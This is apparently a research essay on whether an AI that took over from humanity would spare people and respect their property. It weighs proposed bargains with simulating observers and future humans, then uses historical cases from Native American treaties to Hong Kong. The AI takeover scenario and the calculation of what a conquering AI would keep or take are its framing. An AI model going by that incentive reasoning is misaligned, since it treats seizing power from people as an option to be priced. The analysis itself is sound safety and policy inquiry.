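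Suppose humans keep control in a share p of worlds like ours and AIs take over in the rest. In each world they control, humans give N planets to an AI that would have spared Earth. By sparing Earth, the AI gives up one planet in every world it takes over, so it benefits on average if pN > 1 − p. N must be above 1 when p is 50 percent, above 99 when p is 1 percent, and above 999,999 when p is one in a million.

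In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that p might be far lower than this. He argued that if humans fail badly, the same people may almost never succeed in other quantum branches either. If p is below about 1 in 2⁷⁵, humans could not buy a single star for the losers with all the resources in their universe. Matolcsi replied that if success were that unlikely, Soares would do more good buying malaria bednets than working on AI safety.

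Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks other species could also compensate an AI for sparing humans. He guesses that life forms that evolved naturally, or AIs loyal to them, control about half of all resources, and that many of them would give up some of their share to prevent exterminations. The bargain could work even if they controlled only a thousandth of all resources. If sparing humans takes one part in 100 million of an AI's resources, they would have to give up about one part in 100,000 of their own.

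Soares doubted that such insurance would take few resources, because the species in the pool might tend to fail together. After Matolcsi proposed a bet, they continued the discussion in private, and Soares withdrew one of his main objections, that simulators could not concentrate their resources on AIs likely to exist. He still thinks the most likely buyers are aliens near the AI, who might want humans for their own purposes, and he expects such a future to be weird rather than nice.

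### Observers who want something else

The condition C < jL includes only observers who would punish cruelty to humans. Others might punish an AI for leaving potential rivals alive, or reward it for expanding as fast as possible. If the two kinds of observer were equally likely and equally powerful, their effects would cancel out, and the AI would have no reason to give up even a little to spare humans. The case for sparing them therefore depends on how much more likely the first kind is than the second.

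Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that a victorious AI could be one of these observers and run simulations in which young AIs get away with killing humans. If AIs win in 99 percent of worlds and humans in 1 percent, the AIs could run 99 times as many simulations with the same resources per world. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would require far more resources than the simulations. Humans might give many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values every planet equally would not give more than one to get one. Bushnaq also doubted that the number of simulations should matter, since an AI that compares policies would care only about how often humans win and how much they give.

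Matolcsi expects the descendants of a successful humanity to be among the most likely simulators of Earth at this point in history, because they would have a special reason to be interested in it. This is a plausible reason to think kind observers are somewhat more common. If an AI would lose everything after a bad verdict, a one-in-a-million surplus of kind observers would justify a year's delay, but it would not justify making a takeover even slightly less likely to succeed.

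Alien observers are a weaker deterrent. Matolcsi thinks expanding civilisations probably live at least 100 million light-years away, since nearer ones would already have conquered Earth. Even if an AI and such a civilisation expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would take at least 50 million years to meet. An AI with a yearly δ of 0.999999 would give a penalty 50 million years in the future only about 2 × 10⁻²² of its full weight. The aliens would also have to learn what had happened on Earth and see it as a danger to themselves.

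*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* argues more generally that simulated tests give strong agents a reason to protect weak ones. It suggests that the more people discuss and intend to run such tests, the more evidence an AI has that someone will. It also urges people to be kind to weaker countries and animals.

### Whether humans would pay

Matolcsi's proposal also has a commitment problem. Humans would have to make the promise while they are afraid of AI and keep it after they have won. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, objected in the discussion of Matolcsi's post that people today can't bind their later selves. He compared the promise to a child's resolution to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. But Dai thinks even that share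 could matter a lot to people who, unlike most people today, had a good use for every extra galaxy.

An AI does not need to be certain that humans would keep their promise. If it thought it had only a 10 percent chance of receiving the ten planets, the expected reward would be one planet, and it would need a j above 50 percent instead of 9 percent. Humans could restore the original threshold by offering 100 planets, but a larger promise would be more tempting to break. Buck Shlegeris advised against any firm commitment because acausal trade might be dangerous. He preferred that people promise to think it through after they had a friendly superintelligence.

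### What the AI would have to leave humans

How much humans would keep depends on what the observers reward. By Yudkowsky's figures, eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. If observers cared only whether humans survived, an AI could move people into cramped habitats and use the planet for something else. Matolcsi would give the full ten planets only if the AI left humanity free on Earth, and would give less for each person it killed. He would still give two planets if it permanently left only some people alive and free.

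His full terms would let humans keep a whole planet, which is more than bare survival. But the AI could take everything beyond Earth without asking, and he does not make the reward depend on whether it honours property titles from before the takeover. Larger demands would raise C. If humans owned a fifth of the companies that went on to settle other stars, the AI would have to give up a fifth of everything to respect their shares. Even if it would lose all the rest after a bad verdict, it would respect them only if it thought the chance of a judgment was above one in four. The argument from observers is strongest when the AI has to give up very little, so it protects rentiers' investments much less than their lives.

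## United States treaties with Native American nations

The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. These treaties are a good test of whether a rising power keeps its promises to protect its reputation. For most of that time, the government expected to negotiate with many more nations, and those nations could see how it had treated the earlier ones. If the prospect of future dealings were enough to restrain the government, it should have kept honoring its treaties after force became easy to use. The nations also resembled human landowners facing a strong AI, because settlers wanted their land and could farm it without the nations' help.

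### When buying land was cheaper than fighting for it

The early republic had little money and hardly any army, and Native nations could defend themselves well. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was too serious to risk over a few intruders. War would also have interrupted a profitable fur trade, as the Independent Institute points out, and might have pushed Native nations into alliances with Britain or Spain.

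Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, model the choice settlers and Native nations faced. Each side first decides whether to press its claim to a piece of land. If both do, they either agree on a price or fight. Fighting is wasteful, so they should normally agree. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that this could change if one side expected to lose less by fighting, or if both found it harder to negotiate.

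A standing army made fighting cheaper for settlers because other people did the fighting and paid for it. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 points to both the settlers and a Native nation. The settlers have an 80 percent chance of winning it in a war, which would cost them 50 points and the nation 10. Fighting is then worth 30 points to the settlers, so they would pay up to 70 for the land. Fighting is worth 10 points to the nation, so both sides would prefer a sale at any price between 10 and 70 to a war. If the army covers 45 of the settlers' 50 points, fighting is worth 75 to them and they would pay at most 25.

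The nation now gets a worse price, and war is more likely. A nation that thought it had a 40 percent chance of winning would ask for at least 30 points. Settlers would have paid that before they had an army, but now they would rather fight.

Anderson and McChesney's counts of treaties and battles fit this account. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade, according to a newspaper summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. The Mexican War of the 1840s left the country with a standing army, and battles outnumbered treaties for the next three decades. The number of battles rose sharply after the army grew again in the Civil War. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the peaceful period slightly earlier, to about 1830.

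The counts can't show how much of the change was due to the army. At the same time, settlers were moving onto the Plains, where nations followed the bison and had less clearly defined land rights. Anderson and McChesney think this made bargaining harder. Treaties stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, though the government kept making agreements with Native nations under other names.

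### How the terms followed power

A treaty might avoid a war and still give the weaker side very little. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the US government used its superior military strength to push down the prices it paid for Native land.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that Anderson and McChesney treat raiding and trading as alternatives, when settlers often did both. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the nation chooses how hard to resist. Violence includes threats, as well as settling in ways that thinned out the game and spread disease. Settlers then offer a price, and if the nation refuses, the two sides go to war. Settlers use violence before they negotiate because it lets them pay less. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that a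 nation is more likely to sell peacefully if it depends heavily on the settlers' economy, because it then values the payment more. A peaceful sale may therefore reflect dependence rather than respect for property.

The most systematic evidence on the terms comes from Spirling's study of about 600 treaties and later agreements signed between 1784 and 1911. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) describes how he digitized the documents and used software to measure how similar their language was. He then placed them on a scale from mild to harsh, using what historians knew about some typical examples to tell which end was which. The abstract of the original article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, adds that he checked the scale against the words the treaties used.

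Spirling examined whether terms changed in 1871, when the president lost the power to make these treaties and the House of Representatives gained a say in the agreements that replaced them. He found little sign of a change. The terms had become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

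By Anderson and McChesney's counts, treaties still outnumbered battles in the 1820s, so the United States began to drive harder bargains well before it fought more often than it negotiated. As in the earlier bargaining examples, the stronger side could get better terms without a war.

Spirling's scale measures only the text of the treaties, so a generous treaty counts as generous even if the government later ignored it. Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021) examined how much land the nations ultimately kept in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*. They compared the earliest documented location of each tribe in the contiguous United States with the land it has today.

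| | Historical period | Present day |
|---|---|---|
| Area with at least one tribe | 7.01 million km² | 0.43 million km² |
| Sum of all tribes' areas, counting shared land once for each tribe | 54.9 million km² | 98.9% less |
| Tribes with no recognised land | – | 42.1% |
| Average share of its old area kept by a tribe that still has land | – | 2.6% |

Tribes had to move an average of 239 kilometres. Their present lands get about 23 percent less rain than their old ones and are less likely to lie over oil and gas.

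These figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's historical land if the tribe had any territory there, which may overstate the loss, though gaps in the records have the opposite effect. Their present-day figure includes large parts of Oklahoma where private, non-Native owners hold most of the land. The figures also don't distinguish land that nations sold willingly from land that settlers seized. But even allowing for large errors, nations that survived kept at most a few percent of their land, which is much closer to bare survival than to full respect for property.

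### The Cherokee treaties

The Cherokee had a strong claim to their land. In a 1791 treaty, the United States "solemnly" guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. They farmed, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. If clear land rights make peaceful trade easier, as Anderson and McChesney argue, the United States should have tried to get Cherokee land only by making a fair offer.

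Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the east. The act did not authorise him to remove anyone by force. Two years later the Supreme Court held in Worcester v. Georgia that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make Georgia respect Cherokee independence, and the state gave Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery while the Cherokee were still living on it.

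In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up about 7 million acres in the east for $5 million. The Cherokee government protested that the signers had no authority to sell. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began to march the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and several thousand died.

The government kept up the appearance of a sale even though it could have annexed the land outright. This suggests it cared somewhat about its reputation, or at least about its own laws. But the Cherokee benefited little from this concern, because the government could choose whom to buy from.

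### The Black Hills and Lone Wolf

The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 followed a war that the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, had effectively won. The United States agreed to abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. It set aside a large reservation that included the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. Any later sale of reservation land required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men.

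This clause was meant to solve the commitment problem, but it lasted less than ten years. An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874. The government offered to buy them, the Lakota refused, and the army stopped keeping miners out. In the war that followed, the Lakota and their allies destroyed much of George Custer's regiment at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. The army sent more soldiers, and within a year Crazy Horse had surrendered and Sitting Bull had fled to Canada, as Spartacus Educational's *Indian Wars* recounts.

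By then the bison herds were disappearing, and many Sioux lived on government rations. In August 1876, Congress said it would stop paying for their food until the Sioux gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress took the hills anyway in February 1877. Plains Humanities cites this surrender as an example of consent obtained only through fraud and duress.

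The Kiowa and Comanche had a similar clause in an 1867 treaty. In 1900 Congress approved a sale of most of their reservation, although the government's own count showed too few signatures. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. In Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation by passing a later law, and that courts would presume Congress had acted in good faith. The government had already opened more than 2 million acres to settlers.

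In Worcester, the Supreme Court upheld a nation's rights, but nobody enforced the ruling. Seventy years later, the Court no longer claimed the power to stop Congress from breaking a treaty. Each treaty contained a safeguard against what happened, but the stronger side decided for itself whether the safeguard still applied.

### A promise cheap enough to keep

The United States has kept part of its 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua with the Six Nations of the Iroquois for more than two centuries. When it signed the treaty, it was fighting a confederacy of nations in the Ohio country and wanted the Six Nations to stay out of the war. It returned land to the Seneca, one of the six, and promised not to disturb their "free use and enjoyment" of it, according to the history website Bunk. It also promised the Six Nations goods worth $4,500 a year, and it still pays this annuity, partly in cotton cloth.

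In 1838 the government negotiated another treaty, which Bunk calls corrupt, to send the Iroquois west, but many stayed. In the 1960s the Army Corps of Engineers built the Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania. Its reservoir took about 10,000 acres of Seneca land and forced some 600 people to move. The Seneca cited the 1794 treaty, but federal courts allowed the dam because Congress had authorised it. Congress later paid about $15 million in compensation.

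Stopping the annuity would save almost nothing, since all future payments together are worth $90,000 at a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95. The government kept this promise while it broke the one that stood in the way of a large dam. A party that cared a little about its reputation would behave this way, but so would a bureaucracy that kept making an old payment out of habit. The annuity is therefore no evidence that reputation can protect anything valuable.

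### Remedies a century late

In United States v. Sioux Nation (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux fair payment for the Black Hills. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the estimated value of the land in 1877, plus 5 percent simple interest a year, for a total of about $105 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

The Sioux spent decades trying to sue the United States for taking their land. They needed Congress's permission to sue, which they got in 1920, but they lost the case in 1942. Congress set up a commission to hear Native claims in 1946, but it could award only money. After the Sioux lost again on a procedural point, Congress passed a law in 1978 that let the courts reconsider the case. At each stage, the Sioux could seek a remedy only with the consent of the government that had taken the land.

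A penalty this late could hardly have deterred anyone. If Congress had known in 1877 that it would have to pay $105 million in 1980, then at a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95, this would have mattered to it as much as paying about $530,000 immediately, or 3 percent of the value of the land.

McGirt v. Oklahoma (2020) also concerned an old promise by the United States, which had guaranteed the Muscogee (Creek) Nation a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma when it removed them from the Southeast. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Congress had never formally ended their reservation, which covers about 3 million acres and includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma therefore could not prosecute Native people for serious crimes committed there. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the ruling to other reservations, including that of the Cherokee.

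*Indian Canon Originalism* explains that since 1832 courts have interpreted Indian treaties under a special rule that generally favours the nations when the wording is unclear. But the main reason for the result in McGirt was that Congress had broken up the reservation's land without ever saying that the reservation had ended. Congress could still end it. The ruling took no land from anyone, so it was much easier to accept than an order to return Tulsa would have been.

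The nations could not have forced either decision on the United States, and they had even less military power in 1980 than in 1877. They won because they could bring cases in courts that the government obeyed, and because by then many other Americans thought they had been wronged. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find a similar effect in their model, where a nation suffers less violence and gets a higher price when outside activists make it easier for the nation to resist. A weak party can therefore recover something through the stronger side's law and politics, though Native nations recovered mostly money and legal authority, and very little land.

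### Whether removal was a mistake

Assadi considers it highly debatable whether taking all the nations' land served American interests. He argues that Jefferson's policy was working. Jefferson wanted Native people to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without harm. Jackson abandoned this approach, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi says other nations then found it much harder to take American offers seriously, which made the Indian Wars worse.

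Removal was probably expensive for the federal government. According to a list reprinted by Access Genealogy, the army employed 3,926 soldiers against the Cherokee and 41,122 in Florida, where the Seminole refused to leave. Historians commonly put the cost of the Florida war at more than $30 million. At the government's minimum price for public land, $1.25 an acre, the 7 million acres from the Cherokee would have brought in less than $9 million. Good cotton land was worth more than the minimum, though, and the United States gained land from other nations too.

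There is less evidence that the United States suffered from losing the trust of Native nations. The Seminole went to war in 1835 to resist their own removal, before the army removed the Cherokee. Other nations kept signing treaties, including large ones on the Plains in 1851, 1867 and 1868. Some leaders, such as Sitting Bull, refused to sign, and distrust may well have made others more willing to fight. But a bad reputation does little harm when the people who know about it have no alternative. A nation that no longer trusted the United States could not sell its land to anyone else, because American law recognised no other buyer, and if it refused to sell, settlers might come anyway.

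Jefferson's policy might not have secured the remaining land either. The Cherokee had become the kind of farmers he wanted, and by the 1820s they refused to sell any more land. The United States would have had to offer much better terms or let them stay.

Over the whole period, the United States gained an enormous amount of land. The Independent Institute reports that Native nations had received some $800 million for their land by the twentieth century. That is roughly 50 cents an acre for the area that Farrell and colleagues show they lost. Much of that land would have changed hands without removal, so we can't tell from this figure whether Jackson's policy was profitable. But it shows how much the United States could gain by paying the low prices its power allowed.

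The people who gained from breaking treaties were often not the ones who bore the burden. Georgians won Cherokee farms in a lottery, while soldiers and taxpayers from the whole country carried out and funded the removal. Even when the government wanted to honor a treaty, it had trouble controlling its citizens. In an early case described in *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, Kentucky militiamen murdered a Shawnee chief who was carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that protected him. In 1852 the Senate rejected 18 treaties with California nations, and one of the state's senators explained that the whole army could not have kept miners off the reserved land. A group of AIs might also have trouble controlling its members if most of them valued a good reputation but a few could profit by seizing human property.

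Assadi could answer that a far-sighted AI would not repeat Jackson's mistakes, because it would give more weight to the wars and distrust that followed. But such an AI would also give more weight to the land, which kept producing crops and minerals long after the wars ended.

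## Other agreements with partners who lost their power

The United States may have been an unusually bad partner, so this section covers other governments that owed something to people who had once been strong. In each case below except Tasmania, the weaker side obtained an agreement or a settled right while it had leverage, and that leverage then declined. We know most of what followed. The colonists in Tasmania never signed a treaty, so that case shows what could happen without one.

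### Princes the British Empire could use

Conquerors often leave the conquered some of their property. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because it was easier to run Mexico through people whom others already obeyed. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. In Thompson's taxation model, a patient ruler likewise spares people for what they produce.

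British rule in India worked in a similar way. Many Indian princes made treaties with the East India Company when it still needed allies against its rivals. After defeating those rivals, the Company left hundreds of princes on their thrones, and Assadi points out that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The British only partly respected what the princes owned, since they controlled the princes' foreign relations and could depose them.

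Whether Indian princes kept their states also depended on British policy. Between 1848 and 1856 the East India Company annexed Satara, Jhansi, Nagpur and several other states, often because a ruler had died without a natural heir. In 1857 much of northern India revolted, and the Rani of Jhansi became one of the rebel leaders. Other princes helped the British. Datar's *Who betrayed Sardar Patel?* quotes the governor-general, Lord Canning, calling them "breakwaters in the storm". In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to honour the princes' treaties, and the annexations largely stopped.

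The revolt had many causes, but it is good evidence for Assadi's view that taking property from some owners can turn others against the taker. It also shows the limits of that view. The British changed course because princes could still raise troops and keep order cheaply, and an AI would have no such reason to spare humans who could do neither.

### India's promise to the princes

In 1947 India had 555 princely states, with 28 percent of its population. When Britain left, each ruler could join India or Pakistan or try to stay independent. Vallabhbhai Patel, India's deputy prime minister, persuaded nearly all of those within India's reach to join and then to dissolve their states. In return, India guaranteed each ruler a privy purse, a tax-free yearly payment to him and his successors.

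Datar puts the purses at about 8.5 percent of each state's revenue. They ranged from 4.3 million rupees a year for the Nizam of Hyderabad to 192 rupees for the ruler of Katodia, and 398 of the 555 rulers got less than 50,000. The purses would total about 60 million rupees a year at first. The princes handed over 770 million rupees in cash and investments, about 12,000 miles of railway, and the power to tax their subjects.

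Patel told the Constituent Assembly in 1949 that the payments were a small price, given the princes' "capacity for mischief and trouble". But the princes gave up that capacity at once, while India was to pay them indefinitely, so they had nothing left to withhold if the payments stopped.

Patel tried to make up for this with legal protections. The constitution charged the purses to a central fund, so Parliament could not refuse them in its yearly budget votes, and required lawmakers to have due regard to the rulers' other privileges. India paid the purses for more than twenty years. A speaker in the Rajya Sabha (1967), the upper house of Parliament, cited the home minister's figure of 910 million rupees paid by then.

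By then several princes had joined the opposition Swatantra Party and beaten candidates of the ruling Congress party. In June 1967 Congress resolved to abolish the purses. The lower house passed an amendment to do so in September 1970, but the upper house vote of 149 to 75 was a fraction of a vote short of the two-thirds needed. A few hours later the president withdrew recognition from every ruler, which would have ended the payments anyway.

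The princes sued and won, with nine of eleven judges on the Supreme Court of India ruling against the president. In *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India* (1970), Justice Shah held that the government could not abolish rulership merely because it thought the institution incompatible with democracy and equality. But after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a landslide in 1971, Parliament amended the constitution, and the purses ended on 28 December that year without compensation. Former rulers later asked the Supreme Court to strike down the amendment for destroying a basic feature of the constitution, but the court upheld it in 1993.

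The purses had become cheap by the time India abolished them. The yearly total had fallen to about 40 million rupees, and many purses shrank each time an heir succeeded. Even if they had never shrunk again, the remaining payments would have been worth only 800 million rupees at a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95. The United States still pays the Six Nations their small annuity, but India abolished the purses despite their low cost, so a low cost evidently isn't enough to protect a promise. Cancelling a small payment of cotton cloth would win no votes in the United States, whereas Indian voters could see the purses as a privilege of birth, and the princes had used their remaining influence against the government.

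The official reason for the change would apply just as well to humans living off their assets among AIs. According to the Gazette of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971), the privileges were "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". In the debate recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), A. P. Jain said that the promises had been wise when some rulers were negotiating with Pakistan, but times had changed. T. Chengalvaroyan cited the international law doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a party from a treaty. Such a doctrine is dangerous for a party that loses power, because that loss can itself count as the change of circumstances.

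Chengalvaroyan also answered critics who asked whether India would repudiate its loans and pensions next. India repudiated neither. Dahyabhai Patel, who opposed the amendment, recalled asking a minister why India would honour an international commitment over the Kutch border but not its word to the princes. The minister had replied that the Kutch commitment concerned India's reputation in the world, while the promise to the princes was an internal matter. India was at war with Pakistan at the time of the debate, and another member interrupted Patel to say that Indian troops had just taken some of the disputed land in Kutch.

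So lenders could treat the princes as a special case, much as AIs might treat humans. Indian landowners had more reason to worry, because a day earlier the same house had passed an amendment that weakened owners' claims to full compensation when the state took their property. But the princes' loss was part of a wider campaign against large fortunes, so it can't show that breaking one promise led to breaking the others.

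### How Japan bought out the samurai

Samurai stipends were far more expensive. For centuries, Japan's warrior families had received hereditary incomes from their lords in return for military service. After the Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it had to pay the stipends itself. They consumed as much as half of state revenue, according to the wiki Samurai Archives. From 1873 the government also had a conscript army, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

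In December 1873, Japan's government invited samurai with stipends under 100 koku of rice, about 18,000 litres, to exchange them for a grant, half in cash and half in government certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)*. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874 and made conversion compulsory in 1876. Under the final terms, given in *Samurai disestablished*, people with stipends of 1,000 yen or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years of income, at 5 percent interest. Those with smaller stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years of income, at up to 7 percent.

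| Value of the bond | Interest rate | Yearly interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years' stipend | 5% | 25% |
| 7.5 years' stipend | 5% | 37.5% |
| 14 years' stipend | 7% | 98% |

The Samurai Archives put the losses at 10 to 75 percent of income. The richest families lost the largest share, though many could afford it. A poor samurai might keep nearly all of his stipend, but it had never been enough to live on. Inflation soon reduced what the interest could buy.

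The government could probably have paid less, but most of its leaders came from samurai families and had reason to fear other samurai. In 1877 Saigō Takamori, a former member of the government, led tens of thousands of samurai from Satsuma in a rebellion, which the conscript army defeated within the year.

After that defeat, the samurai could no longer threaten anyone, yet the government did not cancel their bonds. By then the bonds were part of the national debt and owners could sell them. New banks, including one that former lords founded in 1877, held them as capital. A default would have hurt these banks and made it harder for the government to borrow. The samurai lost much of their income in the conversion, but what remained became safer because other people now depended on the same bonds. The equivalent for humans would be to hold the same kinds of shares and bonds as AIs, instead of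 a special pension that AIs could cancel without affecting their own savings.

### Land that settlers wanted

In February 1840, Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand, and more than 500 chiefs had signed it by the end of the year. There were perhaps 80,000 Māori and only about 2,000 Europeans in the country, so the British had good reason to negotiate. The English text transferred sovereignty to the Crown and guaranteed Māori the "undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished to keep them. The Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, gave the Crown a more limited right to govern and promised the chiefs they would keep their authority.

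The treaty also made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Māori land, which kept prices low. In 1848 the Crown bought a large part of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000, and then failed to set aside the reserves it had promised.

Settlers outnumbered Māori by the end of the 1850s. War over land broke out in 1860, and Britain sent thousands of soldiers. British taxpayers paid most of the expense, which made fighting cheaper for the settlers who wanted the land, as on the American frontier. Under an 1863 law the government confiscated about 3 million acres, some of it from people who had not fought, though it later returned or paid for part of the land. A new land court replaced shared ownership with individual titles, which settlers could buy more easily. By the early 1890s Māori held about a sixth of the country, and by 1896 their population was only about 42,000.

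The courts did not help Māori at first. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, arguing that Māori had had no government capable of transferring it. The stronger side used the weakness of its partner's institutions as a reason to disregard the agreement. AIs that considered human institutions primitive could reason the same way.

A century later, Māori protests and votes led to some redress. In 1975 Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 it let the tribunal consider claims going back to 1840. In most cases the tribunal can only recommend remedies, but the government has since negotiated settlements with many tribes. Waikato-Tainui agreed in 1995 to land and money worth NZ$170 million, and Ngāi Tahu agreed to the same sum in 1998. In both settlements, the government promised further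 payments if the total for all tribes passed NZ$1 billion in 1994 dollars. The total has since passed that amount, and the government has made further payments to both tribes.

These settlements returned only a small part of what the tribes had lost. Reputation with trading partners cannot fully explain why New Zealand returned even that much, because it had little to fear from tribes it had already dispossessed. By then Māori were fellow citizens, many with European relatives, and they had held seats in Parliament since 1867.

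The colonists in Tasmania made no treaty. Assadi's claim that they found no authorities to negotiate with is doubtful. The Aboriginal Tasmanians fought back as settlers spread across their hunting grounds, and killed around 200 colonists. The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828 and two years later sent some 2,200 men across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people from the settled districts. The men captured almost nobody. Arthur's negotiator, George Augustus Robinson, then talked with Aboriginal leaders and persuaded most of the survivors to leave. The colony moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Only 47 were left when the colony closed the settlement in 1847. Aboriginal families descended from other survivors still live in Tasmania.

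Negotiation was evidently possible, even if no single leader could speak for everyone. Arthur later wrote that it had been a mistake not to make a treaty when the colony began. In the AXRP interview, Assadi also gives two stronger reasons for treating Tasmania as an extreme case: the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property law.

The Treaty of Waitangi explains at most part of the difference between the two colonies. Māori were far more numerous than the Tasmanians and had many muskets. That strength won them the treaty, but it would also have made them harder to destroy without one.

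### A promise in front of the world

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in December 1984. Britain agreed to hand over the territory on 1 July 1997, and China promised it a high degree of autonomy and an unchanged capitalist system for 50 years. The declaration expressly protected private property, inheritance and foreign investment, and freedom of speech and assembly. Both governments registered the declaration with the United Nations, but it set up no court to enforce its terms.

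Britain could not have held Hong Kong by force, and its lease on most of the territory was about to expire. China's main reason to keep its promise was Hong Kong's value as a port and financial centre. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent as large as the mainland's in 1997 but less than 3 percent by 2020, because the mainland had grown so much faster.

China has kept some of its promises about Hong Kong much better than others. In 2017 its foreign ministry called the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. In June 2020, after a year of mass protests, Beijing imposed a national security law, and in 2021 it cut the number of directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain says China is still breaching the declaration, which China denies. But Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and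 free movement of capital, and most owners have kept their property.

Foreign observers watched throughout but did not save Hong Kong's political freedoms, even though several governments protested and the United States imposed sanctions. Investors probably had more influence, because China still profits from a financial centre they trust. But property rights became less secure for the government's opponents. In 2021 the authorities froze assets of the company that published *Apple Daily*, a newspaper critical of Beijing, and the paper closed within days. As in India, people lost more after they used their remaining freedom to oppose the stronger side.

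Some people in Hong Kong could also leave. Britain opened a new visa route to many of them in 2021, and more than 150,000 have moved. Thompson's flight model requires this kind of exit.

### Landowners under the ordinary law

The British aristocracy had property rights that it had written into law while it controlled Parliament, but no treaty with the rest of the country. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain, and their relatives and allies filled both houses. They lost this power as more men gained the vote. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget with new taxes on land and high incomes. Parliament responded in 1911 by removing the Lords' power to block tax laws and allowing them only to delay most other laws.

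Voters could now have taken the estates outright, but chose to tax them. The top rate of estate duty, a tax on property at death, was 8 percent in 1894, 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. A family whose estate neither grew nor avoided any tax would have 78 percent of it left after three deaths at the 1894 rate, 22 percent at the 1919 rate and less than 1 percent at the 1949 rate.

Many families sold land or gave up their country houses. Others avoided much of the tax by giving property to their heirs early or putting it in trusts. Parliament also taxed farmland less heavily. Aristocratic and gentry families still own a large part of England. In Ireland, where tenants had fought their landlords for decades, a 1903 law lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid a 12 percent bonus to landlords who sold.

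These landowners are the closest historical match for human rentiers among AIs. Their protection came mostly from holding land under the same law as everyone else. A factory owner or a farmer who wanted secure title to his own property had reason to support courts that also protected a duke's. Rich industrialists also bought estates, and their children married into titled families. This legal arrangement is close to the shared law Hanson hopes for, but it didn't stop voters from choosing high tax rates that fell mainly on the largest fortunes.

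### Comparing the outcomes

The table assigns each case to the nearest of the four outcomes. These are judgments about property, and some cases fall between two outcomes.

| Case | What supported respect for the weaker side | What weakened it | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes under British rule | Usefulness as local rulers | British control and, before 1857, annexations | Between full respect and heavy taxation |
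| Indian princes after 1947 | Constitutional guarantee, courts, falling payments | No further use for them, opposition to the ruling party | Heavy taxation: they lost the purses but kept much private wealth |
| Samurai | Ties to officials, fear of revolt, bonds that banks also held | Expense of the stipends, a conscript army | Heavy taxation |
| Māori | Early military strength, later votes and a tribunal | Settlers' demand for land | Close to bare survival, with limited redress later |
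| Hong Kong | Usefulness to China, foreign investors | Mainland growth, political conflict | Full respect for most property so far, but not for political rights |
| British landowners | Common property law, intermarriage | Voters' demand for taxes | Heavy taxation |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No lasting support | Demand for land, no treaty | Close to elimination |

Heavy taxation is the most common outcome among these cases, and the worst results came where newcomers wanted land they could use without the people living on it. The Native American nations belong in the same group as the Māori. Hong Kong is the only case where the stronger side came close to fully respecting the agreement after the weaker side declined, and China's promise still has more than twenty years left.

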